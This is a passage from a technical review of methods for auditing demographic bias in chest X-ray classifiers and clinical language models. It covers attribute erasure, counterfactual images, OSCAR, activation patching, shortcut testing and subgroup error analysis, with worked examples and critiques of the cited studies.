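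Removing race didn't make the models fairer either. Across the six models, the average difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened the gap to 0.079. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look. Some of the gap is probably noise, since small groups have unreliable scores and so tend to come out as the best or worst served.

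Askari and Golnari got less clear results for race when they used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together. With BiomedCLIP, the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. Erasure also moved some errors from one age group to another. The BiomedCLIP classifiers had missed disease in patients aged 80 and over 2.7 points less often than in the largest age group, but after erasure they missed it 3.5 points more often.

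In all three erasure studies, the researchers removed the attribute and then trained a new disease classifier. Their results show whether a classifier can predict disease without the attribute, not whether the original prediction layer used it. A retrained classifier can replace the lost signal with a correlated one, so a drop of 0.0015 does not rule out that the original classifier used race. A stricter test leaves the original prediction layer in place, but there is little evidence from such tests for demographic attributes in medical images. The image studies also only erase attributes, whereas language-model researchers have tried strengthening them to see how the output changes.

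### Changing the image instead

An auditor without access to the model's internals can still change the input. Ideally the auditor would test the model on two X-rays of the same patient that differ only in race. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) calls a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction is the same for both. Since nobody can take the second X-ray, another AI model has to generate it.

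The method assumes that an image results from the sensitive attribute and independent factors, such as anatomy and imaging conditions. Hospital data rarely fit that assumption. If Black patients in the training images have more heart disease, the generator may learn to enlarge the heart when it changes a patient's race from White to Black. The diagnostic model would then correctly raise its estimate of heart disease, but the auditor would mistake the change for racial bias.

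People can check edits to photographs of faces. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes using text prompts to alter features such as beards and hairlines, filtering the results, and asking annotators whether the person's sex had changed and everything else had stayed the same. Radiologists could similarly check edits to sex on a chest X-ray, but not edits to race, which they can hardly recognise. A race classifier could check whether the edit worked, but it might respond to the same confounders as the generator.

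*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that when editing an image changes the prediction, the change may reflect what the generator learned a typical image looks like, or flaws in the editing process, rather than the classifier's decision rule. A useful control is to pass each image through the generator without changing the patient's race and measure how much the prediction changes.

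The same paper proposes building the altered image without a generator, from the regions that matter most to the classifier. This shows what would make the classifier change its diagnosis, but not how the X-ray would look if the patient belonged to another group. Editing the image directly also avoids the generator, and it worked well when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers on COVID-19 X-rays. But auditors can only swap a cue if they know where it is, and nobody has located one for race.

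### Comparing heat maps with OSCAR

OSCAR is a method for locating a shortcut without editing any images (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*). It compares the audited model with two others that the auditor trains. One predicts the sensitive attribute, and the other is trained to diagnose the same disease as the audited model, but on data in which the disease is about equally common in each group.

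The auditor produces a heat map for every test image and every model, showing which areas contributed most to the output. The next step is to divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance and take each region's median rank across the test set. A regression then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain from the other two rankings. OSCAR's main result is the correlation between what is left:

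ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute),

where each e is the list of leftover values. A high ρ means that the audited model departs from the balanced one by giving extra weight to the regions that reveal the attribute.

To test this, Achara and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts into some models. For one set, they chose 10,000 Stanford X-rays so that 99.5% of the images with pleural effusion came from women and 99.5% of those without it came from men. On a balanced test set, the two resulting networks did worse than guessing in their worst combination of sex and diagnosis, where they were right for only 26% and 35% of patients.

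OSCAR's correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for the first network, ResNet50, and 0.76 to 0.80 for the second, InceptionV3. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. For a brain-scan model in which they had tied Alzheimer's disease to sex, it was 0.89. Probes for sex gave a much weaker warning:

| Model | Probe AUROC, biased training | Probe AUROC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
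| Chest X-ray, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-ray, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scan, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The probe score for the ResNet50 X-ray model gives little sign of a problem. The InceptionV3 scores differ noticeably between the biased and balanced models, so a probe can be of some use here. But an auditor of a real product would have only the biased model's score of 0.877, with no balanced version to compare it with.

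When Achara and colleagues removed the sex direction from the biased classifiers, the classifiers' performance did not change, even though their low worst-group accuracy had already shown that they relied on sex. Erasure seems to have left the shortcut intact, possibly because sex was spread over more than one direction. An auditor who trusted the erasure result would have wrongly cleared these models.

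The team also used OSCAR's maps to turn down the suspect regions inside the finished networks and turn up the regions tied to the task. For a model that had learned to link blond hair with women in photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one X-ray model and fell from 35% to 33% in the other. One explanation Achara and colleagues offer is that pleural effusion doesn't always appear in the same place, so a fixed map of regions to turn up or down suits X-rays less well than faces.

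OSCAR still provides only correlational evidence. Both models might look at the lower chest for different reasons, one for fluid and the other for breast tissue. Comparison with a balanced model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The method also needs aligned images and enough data to train two more models. Its correlations were close to zero for X-ray models with a weaker built-in link, so it may not detect the modest associations that are common in hospital data.

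### Changing race and sex inside clinical language models

Counterfactuals are simpler in text, where an auditor can change one word of a clinical note without changing the medical facts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 5,400 comparisons of language models' answers to clinical questions with and without a short demographic description placed before the question. The answer changed in 1,097 comparisons (20.3%). Rates differed widely, and several versions of one medical model, OpenBioLLM, changed more than 60% of their answers. Language models can also change an answer after a trivial rewording, so an auditor should compare these rates with the rate for a neutral description of similar length.

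Editing words doesn't change everything a note reveals about a patient. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. Still, a single internal feature of a language model separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in a smaller model and 0.72 in a larger one. Researchers have therefore tried changing the attribute inside the model.

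In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the gender and race it encodes by activation patching, which copies internal values from one prompt into another. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and inserted the values for "Male" while the model was writing about a patient with multiple sclerosis. Before patching, 94% of the patients were female. Patching one layer at twice the normal strength made every patient male. Race was harder to change and seemed to be spread over more layers.

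They then patched sex or race into hospital summaries of 1,000 patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for female than for male patients, and 8.25 points more often for Black than for white patients. The race figure varied with the wording of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points either way. When the researchers stated the patient's race in the prompt instead, the difference was 4.3 points. They also found small differences in how highly the model ranked the correct diagnosis, but tested only one case for sex and one for race.

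Ahsan and Wallace studied two Gemma 2 models, also from 2024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into features that are easier to interpret, and found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients as well as to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Strengthening it made the models answer more often that a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The rate rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the rate by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models never gave race as a reason in their written explanations.

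These figures show that the models can link race with belligerence, but they overstate how much this matters in ordinary use. The researchers chose the intervention strength using a score that rewarded "yes" answers, and the prompt made the model state the patient's race before it answered.

The team also tried switching race features off. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Switching off the feature cut this to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging risk from a patient's notes or deciding on pain relief, switching features off barely worked. Changing only the stated race significantly shifted the model's preference for "yes" or "no" in all five comparisons, so race clearly influenced the answers, but switching off seven to nine race features moved that preference by at most 2.9%. An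 auditor who ran only the internal test would have concluded that race played almost no part.

The choice of layer could explain such a miss. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports steering 11 language models towards the correct category of diagnosis. The categories were about equally easy to separate at every layer, but the effect of steering depended on the layer. However, Ahsan and Wallace switched off race features in five layers at once and did no better. They suspect that race is entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes, so that removing it would also remove medical information. The controls in the steering study, which include directions found from shuffled labels and directions for the wrong diagnosis, would also suit an audit of race.

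## Retraining models to see whether encoding drives unfairness

A developer can train many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode an attribute, then check whether the versions with stronger encoding have larger subgroup gaps. If encoding causes the unfairness, the gaps should grow as the encoding gets stronger. Otherwise, changing the encoding should have no consistent effect on the gaps.

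The two main studies of this kind seem to contradict each other. Brown and colleagues concluded that the amount of encoding is a poor guide to fairness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models with less encoding tend to be fairer, particularly at hospitals that supplied none of the training images.

### Shortcut testing

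A network learns through many small corrections to its weights. Each correction follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights alters the error fastest. Brown and colleagues gave a chest X-ray network a second output, or head, that predicts the patient's age while the ordinary prediction layer predicts disease. Both outputs send corrections back to the shared backbone, and the experimenter multiplies those from the age head by a factor λ:

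change in backbone weights ∝ −(disease gradient + λ · age gradient).

The backbone learns to make age easier to predict when λ is positive and harder to predict when λ is negative. In the negative case, called adversarial training, the age head keeps learning to predict age from whatever information is left. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary disease model.

Brown and colleagues trained five models at each of 25 values of λ between −0.1 and +0.1, for a total of 125 models per experiment. They then froze each backbone and fitted a new linear probe for age. On an ordinary model for pleural effusion, the probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

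To measure unfairness, the researchers fitted one curve to a model's sensitivity by age and another to its false positive rate by age. The coefficient s is the average steepness of the two curves, and it is zero if neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. The odds of a positive result change by a factor of about e^(10s) for each decade of age. The measure could miss a model that performs worst on middle-aged people, because that model's errors rise and then fall with age.

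The last step is to correlate the age error with s across the 125 models, excluding those with a diagnostic AUROC below 0.8. The cut-off matters because a model that gives every patient the same score has no subgroup gap but is medically useless.

### The same encoding with different consequences

The team ran the test on X-rays from the NIH collection. They also made two other training sets, one biased and one balanced. To make the biased set, they dropped many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In the balanced set, patients with and without effusion had nearly the same average age.

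| Training set | Mean age with / without effusion | AUROC, ordinary model | s, ordinary model | Correlation of age error with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means models with weaker encoding were fairer. The correlation was strong in the biased set, weak but statistically significant in the original one, and absent in the balanced one. Models trained on the biased set also had the highest AUROC, but only on test patients with the same age bias. They did worse on the other two test sets, as one would expect if they relied on a shortcut.

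Brown and colleagues then compared models that encoded age about equally, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but came from different training sets. Disparity, measured as the change in odds per decade of life, averaged 1.6% for the 24 balanced models and 47% for the 43 biased ones. If sensitivity is 70% at one age, a 47% rise in the odds makes it 77% ten years later, while a 1.6% rise makes it 70.3%.

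An auditor who saw only the probe scores would have treated these models as equivalent. In the balanced set, age barely helped predict who had effusion, so training on the disease task did little to make the prediction layer use age, no matter how clearly the backbone encoded it.

The team also checked the method on artificial images, where they knew what the test should find. They added a red or green square to handwritten digits and trained networks to tell whether each digit was below five. When the colour was only weakly related to the correct label, the test detected a shortcut in three of 50 trials, about what chance would produce at the usual significance cut-off. When the relationship was strong, the test detected a shortcut in all 50 trials.

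### Race, acne and a reversed result

For race, Brown and colleagues studied cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in the Stanford X-rays, where the label was more common among Black patients (19.8%) than White patients (11.5%). Here they measured encoding by the race probe's AUROC, so a positive correlation with differences in error rates indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469, meaning that models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences. Some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

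This is some of the most direct evidence that race encoding can contribute to unequal errors in a chest X-ray model. It supports part of the concern that Gichoya and colleagues raised but didn't test. The test detects only whether a link exists, not how many missed diagnoses the shortcut causes, and it covers one diagnosis in data from one hospital.

The skin-image model that missed acne in older patients showed no significant link between encoding and unfairness, although its value of s, 0.058 to 0.076, was higher than those of the biased X-ray models. A developer who removed age because of the probe score would probably have left most of the unfairness in place.

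In another experiment, which used the original NIH data to train a model to separate abnormal X-rays from clear ones, the versions that encoded age more accurately had smaller disparities. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had made too little use of age. For atelectasis, a complete or partial collapse of an area of lung, the original data showed no link between encoding and unfairness. Across the five tests on unaltered data, stronger encoding went with more unfairness in two and less in one, and it made no significant difference in the other two.

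### Thousands of models trained in Boston

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering every combination of four diagnoses, four attributes, six training methods, 12 groups of settings and three repeats. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. One method was ordinary training, two gave more weight to small or badly served groups, two used adversarial training to remove the attribute, and one averaged the network's weights during training.

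They measured the gap in missed disease between two groups for each attribute, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The age gaps were as large as 30 percentage points. After excluding models with an AUROC below 0.7, they correlated the gap with how well a probe recovered the attribute:

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation of encoding with gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
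| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Adversarial training and one of the weighting methods could also close gaps on new Boston patients. Ordinary models missed cardiomegaly about 20 percentage points more often in one of the two age groups than in the other. Some of the adjusted models nearly eliminated this difference and kept a similar AUROC.

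### Choosing a model for another hospital

A model that is fair in Boston may not be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested their models on five other collections, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. For effusion and age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so models with small gaps in Boston nearly always had small gaps elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairs of diagnosis and attribute.

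Gaps between groups can open because moving a model to a new hospital raises its error rate more for one group than another. In one case, a model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The team then asked which measurement in Boston would best identify a model that stays fair elsewhere. They kept only models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary model's and tested eight selection rules across 42 external settings, each a combination of collection, diagnosis and attribute. They compared each rule's choice with the ideal choice, made with knowledge of the external results. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least came closer to this ideal than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston.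 Among the training methods, DANN, an adversarial method, had the smallest average gap at the new sites.

The reported p-value for the first comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, is far too small to come from 42 settings. It seems to result from treating 1,000 random resamples of those settings as separate observations, which greatly overstates the certainty. The settings also overlap, because they reuse the same collections and only Stanford's includes race. The rule is a promising way to choose between models, but 42 related settings aren't enough to show that it works at hospitals in general.

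### Do the two studies conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data for the same diagnosis, whereas the sharpest contrast in Brown and colleagues' study, 1.6% against 47%, is between models trained on different data. A probe score could therefore help rank versions of one model, but its absolute level is of little use for judging a model trained on another dataset.

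The ranking may also not hold between different kinds of model trained elsewhere and tested on the same patients. Among the foundation models that Kim and colleagues compared, DINOv2 tied for the largest loss of diagnostic accuracy after they removed race, yet it had the smallest gap between racial groups. But the losses differed by less than 0.001 AUROC, so their order could easily change.

Two studies still conflict directly on age and the "no finding" label. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between encoding and unfairness in the Boston data, while Brown and colleagues found that more encoding went with less unfairness in the NIH data, where they inverted the label and called it "abnormal". The teams studied different patients and used different measures. One compared the youngest and oldest adults, and the other fitted a trend across all ages. The relationship between encoding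 and unfairness can evidently reverse from one dataset to the next, so a developer needs to check its direction before relying on it.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, offer a theoretical reason why the choice of test hospital matters. They divide the contents of an image into signs of disease and signs of the sensitive attribute. They call a dataset biased if the signs of the attribute help to predict the label even when the signs of disease are already known. Their proof runs as follows:

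1. An ideal model keeps only information that helps it predict the training labels, so it encodes the signs of the attribute only if the training data are biased. Otherwise there is nothing to remove.
2. Removing this information is harmless only if it doesn't help to predict the labels in the test data, which means that the test data must be unbiased.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless.

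Removal can help if the bias disappears at the new hospital. This fits the advantage Yang and colleagues found outside Boston. It also fits four earlier benchmark studies, cited by Jones and colleagues, in which removal methods consistently did worse than ordinary training or other remedies when the test data resembled the training data.

The proof's first step doesn't hold for real networks. Even Glocker and colleagues' network, which was trained on photographs, encoded race. A developer may be able to remove some of this surplus information with little loss of diagnostic performance, even if the model is tested at the hospital that supplied its training data. The proof also concerns lost information about the diagnosis, so it doesn't rule out that removal could narrow the gaps between groups.

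### Could the training method explain the correlation?

Comparisons between models that differ in several ways can be confounded. Suppose ordinary training produces models with a probe AUROC around 0.85 and gaps between groups around 20 points, while giving more weight to small groups produces models with a probe AUROC around 0.75 and gaps around 10 points. Pooling these models would yield a strong correlation between encoding and unfairness, even if the two were unrelated within each method. The weighting might have narrowed the gap directly by improving the model for small groups, and reduced the encoding as a side effect.

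It is unclear how far this applies to the correlations from Boston. Yang and colleagues trained 216 models for each pair of diagnosis and attribute, but the p-values they report correspond to only about 24 to 34 data points per correlation. The points may be averages, or they may come from only some of the models. There were 36 ordinary models per pair, and excluding the least accurate would leave roughly the number the p-values imply. If the points came from those models, differences in training method could not explain the correlations, but differences in settings still might. For instance, the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the weights, could affect both what information a network retains and how well it performs for each group.

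Varying λ is a cleaner design because everything else stays fixed. The effects of encoding can still be confounded with those of accuracy, since a strongly negative λ also disturbs features needed for the diagnosis. Dropping the worst models reduces this problem, but a stricter test would compare only models with nearly equal AUROCs.

Confounding matters less to a developer who is only choosing between finished models. Picking the one with the least encoding is useful as long as such models tend to be the fairest at new hospitals. Confounding matters much more to a developer who plans to reduce the encoding, because that helps only if the encoding was causing the fairness gap.

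### A later test with adjustable removal

Neither study seems to have an exact replication, but Parikh and colleagues came close to one in September 2026. They trained an extra component that alters a chest X-ray network's representations to remove information about sex, with adjustable strength. The task was to detect edema, or fluid in the lungs, in Stanford X-rays. To create a clear difference in disease rates between the sexes, they discarded half the positive images from women, so that about 21% of the women's test images and 31% of the men's showed edema. The results are averages over three training runs.

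| Strength of removal | Sex probe, AUROC | Edema, AUROC | Gap in error rates (points) | Gap in calibration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.839 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.835 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.835 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.830 | 4.8 | 10.1 |

The weakest setting removed most of what the probes could recover about sex, but the gap in error rates barely changed. The next setting hardly changed the probe score but closed most of the gap. At the strongest setting, the gap grew again. The gaps for cardiomegaly followed the same pattern, at 9.2, 7.0, 1.0 and 5.1 points. So even among versions of one model, less encoding doesn't reliably mean a fairer model, and a probe score can't identify the best setting.

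Arithmetic explains why the gap can return. If a representation has the same distribution in men and women, any model that uses only that representation and one threshold must flag the same share of each. The share of a group that a model flags is

q = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · false positive rate,

where π is the group's disease rate. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for everyone, the model would flag about 39% of the men's images and 32% of the women's. To make these shares equal, it must raise at least one of the two rates for women or lower one for men. The only way to have equal shares and equal error rates is to flag ill and well patients equally often, which makes the model useless.

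Flagging the same share of both groups also forces a minimum number of mistakes. If a model flags a share q of a group in which a share π is ill, its error rate in that group is at least |q − π|. When q is the same for both groups, their error rates must therefore add up to at least |π₁ − π₂|, or about 10 percentage points here. This bound has little effect in this example, because a model with an AUROC of 0.84 makes more mistakes than that anyway. It becomes a serious constraint for diseases such as breast cancer, where the groups' rates of illness differ greatly and a good model makes few mistakes.

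Parikh and colleagues prefer to remove information about sex only among patients with the same diagnosis. At the strongest setting, this left a gap of 1.6 points for edema and 1.4 for cardiomegaly, with hardly any loss of AUROC. It also transfers better to another hospital, because representations that match within each diagnosis still match if only the disease rates change, while representations that match overall may not. But patients with the same label can differ medically. If women arrive with more severe edema, making their representations match those of men hides that severity.

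The experiment tested only one attribute, using a difference in disease rates that the researchers created, so the best setting would probably differ for race or age. The increase in the gap from the second-to-last setting to the last is also less certain than it looks in the table, because results at the strongest setting varied by about 1.4 points between training runs.

### Adversarial training may work for another reason

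Parikh and colleagues also tried DANN, the adversarial method that did best at new hospitals in the study by Yang and colleagues. Its gaps were 3.3 points for edema and 3.7 for cardiomegaly, compared with 10.2 and 9.2 for ordinary models in the main experiment, though the two sets of tests may not have used the same mix of patients. Probes could still recover sex from the DANN models with an AUROC of about 0.95.

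DANN can apparently make a model fairer without removing much of the attribute. Parikh and colleagues suggest that it acts as a general regularizer, which keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. DANN's success at new hospitals is therefore weaker evidence for removing demographic information than Yang and colleagues thought. Their finding about choosing the model with the least encoding doesn't depend on whether DANN removes that information, because they measured how much of it each candidate model encoded.

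Askari and Golnari reduced underdiagnosis of younger patients by erasure, which still gives removal some support. Overall, the evidence favours reducing surplus encoding when a test has linked it to unequal errors, but not a general rule that the model with the lowest probe score is the fairest.

### What fairness costs in accuracy and calibration

A developer can close a gap between groups by making the model worse for the group it served best, which researchers call levelling down, so a smaller gap is not always good for patients. In Brown and colleagues' original effusion data, reducing age encoding made the models slightly fairer but lowered their AUROC. In the biased data, it roughly halved the disparity with a small loss of AUROC. Balancing the training set worked better than reducing encoding in either dataset, cutting s from 0.011 to 0.002 with no loss of AUROC.

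Yang and colleagues found that fairer models had little loss of AUROC but worse calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to be ill. When predicting "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores, two measures that fall when many of a model's positive calls are wrong.

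In Parikh and colleagues' strongest setting, the model was poorly calibrated. On average, it overstated women's risk of edema by 6.9 percentage points and understated men's by 3.2. A doctor who reads the score as a probability would treat women and men differently at the same true risk. The harm is smaller if the clinic sees only a yes-or-no result and has checked the error rates at its own threshold.

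### Who can run these tests

Retraining requires the original training images, the training code, a record of each patient's attributes and enough computing power for dozens or hundreds of models. Developers usually have most of these, but outside auditors usually have none. Training similar models on public data isn't a safe substitute. In the comparison of biased and balanced training sets, models of the same design encoded age equally but had very different disparities because their training patients differed.

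Even when a developer runs it, shortcut testing indicates whether the data and design tend to produce a shortcut, not whether the particular model on sale uses one. The developer must also check that varying λ produced a wide range of encoding, because a correlation across nearly identical models means little. Small patient groups can also make the results misleading, since their error rates are unstable.

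Developers often train dozens of candidate models while searching for good settings. They could probe each one and measure its subgroup gaps before discarding it, which would take less compute than retraining models for the audit. An outside auditor could ask for those results, though the candidates may differ too little in how strongly they encode the attribute to reveal a link between encoding and unfairness.

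## Measuring errors by patient group

An outside auditor who can't retrain a model can still run it on patients whose diagnoses are known and count its mistakes in each group. A probe score can't replace this count, because models that encode an attribute equally well can differ greatly in how their mistakes are distributed across groups.

### Underdiagnosis in three X-ray collections

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained ordinary classifiers on each of the Boston, Stanford and NIH collections, and on all three combined. They measured how often each model output "no finding" for patients whose scans were labelled with a disease.

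In the Boston data, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It usually missed disease more often still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it did so more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In *FRAME*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) calculate from the published counts that the rates for Black and white men and women differed by up to 12.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 1.7 points in groups of that size.

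In the NIH data, the rates were instead highest among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that small samples are the reason, but the NIH hospital is also unusual in admitting only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying. The NIH labels also leave out some diseases that the other two collections include, so "no finding" has a slightly different meaning there.

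The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. If the models were simply less accurate for these groups, both kinds of mistake should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were selectively calling these patients healthy.

The ranking reversed when errors were measured as the share of cleared patients who were actually ill. That share tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young patients and 700 of 1,000 old patients are ill. The model clears 75 of the ill young patients (25%) and 70 of the ill old ones (10%), so it misses illness more often in the young. It also clears 560 healthy young patients but only 180 healthy old ones, so an all-clear is wrong for 12% of the young patients who get one and 28% of the old. The share of ill patients missed matters to someone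 who is ill, while a doctor deciding whether to trust an all-clear needs the share of all-clears that are wrong.

### The reply about disease rates and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. They objected that patient groups also differ in disease prevalence and possibly in label quality, which makes it hard to attribute the gaps to the algorithm.

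These two problems can combine, as an invented example shows. A model clears 20% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones in each of two groups, so its error rates are the same for both. The labelling program wrongly marks 10% of healthy scans in each group as ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 500 | 200 |
| Truly healthy | 500 | 800 |
| Healthy but labelled ill | 50 | 80 |
| All scans labelled ill | 550 | 280 |
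| Labelled ill, cleared by the model | 140 | 104 |
| Apparent rate of missed disease | 25% | 37% |

The apparent gap is 12 points, but the real gap is zero. Group B looks worse because fewer of its members are ill, so mislabelled healthy people make up a larger share of its patients labelled ill. The same effect could have raised the missed-disease rate for Boston patients under 20, who are ill much less often than older patients. It can't explain the whole pattern, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the groups with more missed disease, whereas the false alarm rate in this example is 20% in both groups.

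Glocker and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the reply, later matched their test sets for age and disease rates. The race gap for "no finding" disappeared at Stanford and mostly disappeared in Boston. This supports the objection, but the gap for pleural effusion remained.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues wrote that the disparities probably originate in the data, and that nobody had checked whether the labelling program works equally well for every group. The two sides disagree about how much can be concluded from a gap in error rates. A gap caused by wrong labels in the test set may not harm patients, but one caused by a real difference in illness, such as milder disease in one group, does harm them, even though the model may treat similar patients alike.

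### Ranking and thresholds

A gap in error rates between groups can arise in two ways that need different remedies. The model may be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in one group, or it may tell them apart equally well in both groups but give one group higher or lower scores overall.

Suppose healthy patients' scores are normally distributed around 0 and ill patients' scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The clinic flags everyone who scores at least 1.

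| Group | Centre, healthy | Centre, ill | Threshold | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 31% | 93% |
| The same, with its own threshold | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| Disease harder to detect | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 16% | 69% |
| The same, with its own threshold | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 31% | 84% |

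Raising every score in a group by 0.5 nearly doubles its false alarms and more than halves its missed cases, but leaves the AUROC unchanged because the patients in the group stay in the same order. Setting a separate threshold for the group completely reverses both changes. If the disease is harder to detect in a group, lowering the threshold only reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, so the group needs a better model.

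A shift in scores produces more of one mistake and less of the other, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern. Yang and colleagues found it again in a newer model that learned from images and text together. On Boston X-rays, that model's rates of missed disease for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

A shift also matters when a hospital uses the scores to decide whose scan a doctor reads first. In the example, an ill patient from the comparison group outranks a healthy patient from the higher-scoring group 86% of the time. With the groups reversed, the figure is 96%. Each group's own AUROC does not show this difference because it compares patients only with others in the same group.

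### Race gaps in ten chest X-ray models

Lotfinia and colleagues measured both kinds of gap in ten frozen models. For each model, they trained prediction layers for 13 chest X-ray findings, giving 130 combinations of model and finding. They tested these on pooled images from several hospitals. The median difference between the best-served and worst-served racial groups was 0.082 in AUROC, 17.7 percentage points in sensitivity and 24.5 percentage points in the false positive rate.

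Part of the gap between racial groups reflects differences between hospitals. Four of the six collections don't record race, and the analysis put all their patients into the group "Other", where they supplied 76% of that group's test images. Analysing race within the two hospitals that do record it would separate the effect of race from the effect of hospital, but *FRAME* doesn't do this.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured the race gap separately for each X-ray view in two of the models. The median gap in AUROC was 0.066 on X-rays taken from front to back and 0.090 on those taken from back to front. Neither differed significantly from the 0.081 for both views together. The gaps between views and between hospitals were larger, at 0.100 and 0.095.

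A model can have a race gap in diagnostic AUROC without having learned to encode race during pretraining. One of the ten models was an untrained network, from which a linear probe typically recovered race with an AUROC of only 0.66, compared with up to 0.87 for the others. Yet even after the best of nine bias-reduction methods, the median race gap in diagnostic AUROC was between 0.063 and 0.081 for all ten models.

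Race encoding could still contribute to the gap, because the prediction layer on top of the untrained network could have used the race information that was left. The gap could also arise because patients without the disease in question are less healthy in some groups than in others. Someone with no fluid around the lungs may still have an enlarged heart and have been X-rayed at the bedside. If both raise the score for fluid, the model will rank patients less well in groups where they are common. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against attributing the gap to what foundation models learn about race.

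### Chance in small groups

A test's ability to detect AUROC differences between groups depends mostly on how many ill patients the smallest group has, so finding no difference is weak evidence when that number is small. Lotfinia and colleagues use an approximation that gives an AUROC of 0.80 a standard error of about √(0.071/n) when n patients are ill and many are healthy. The 95% interval is therefore about ±0.03 with 400 ill patients and about ±0.12 with 20.

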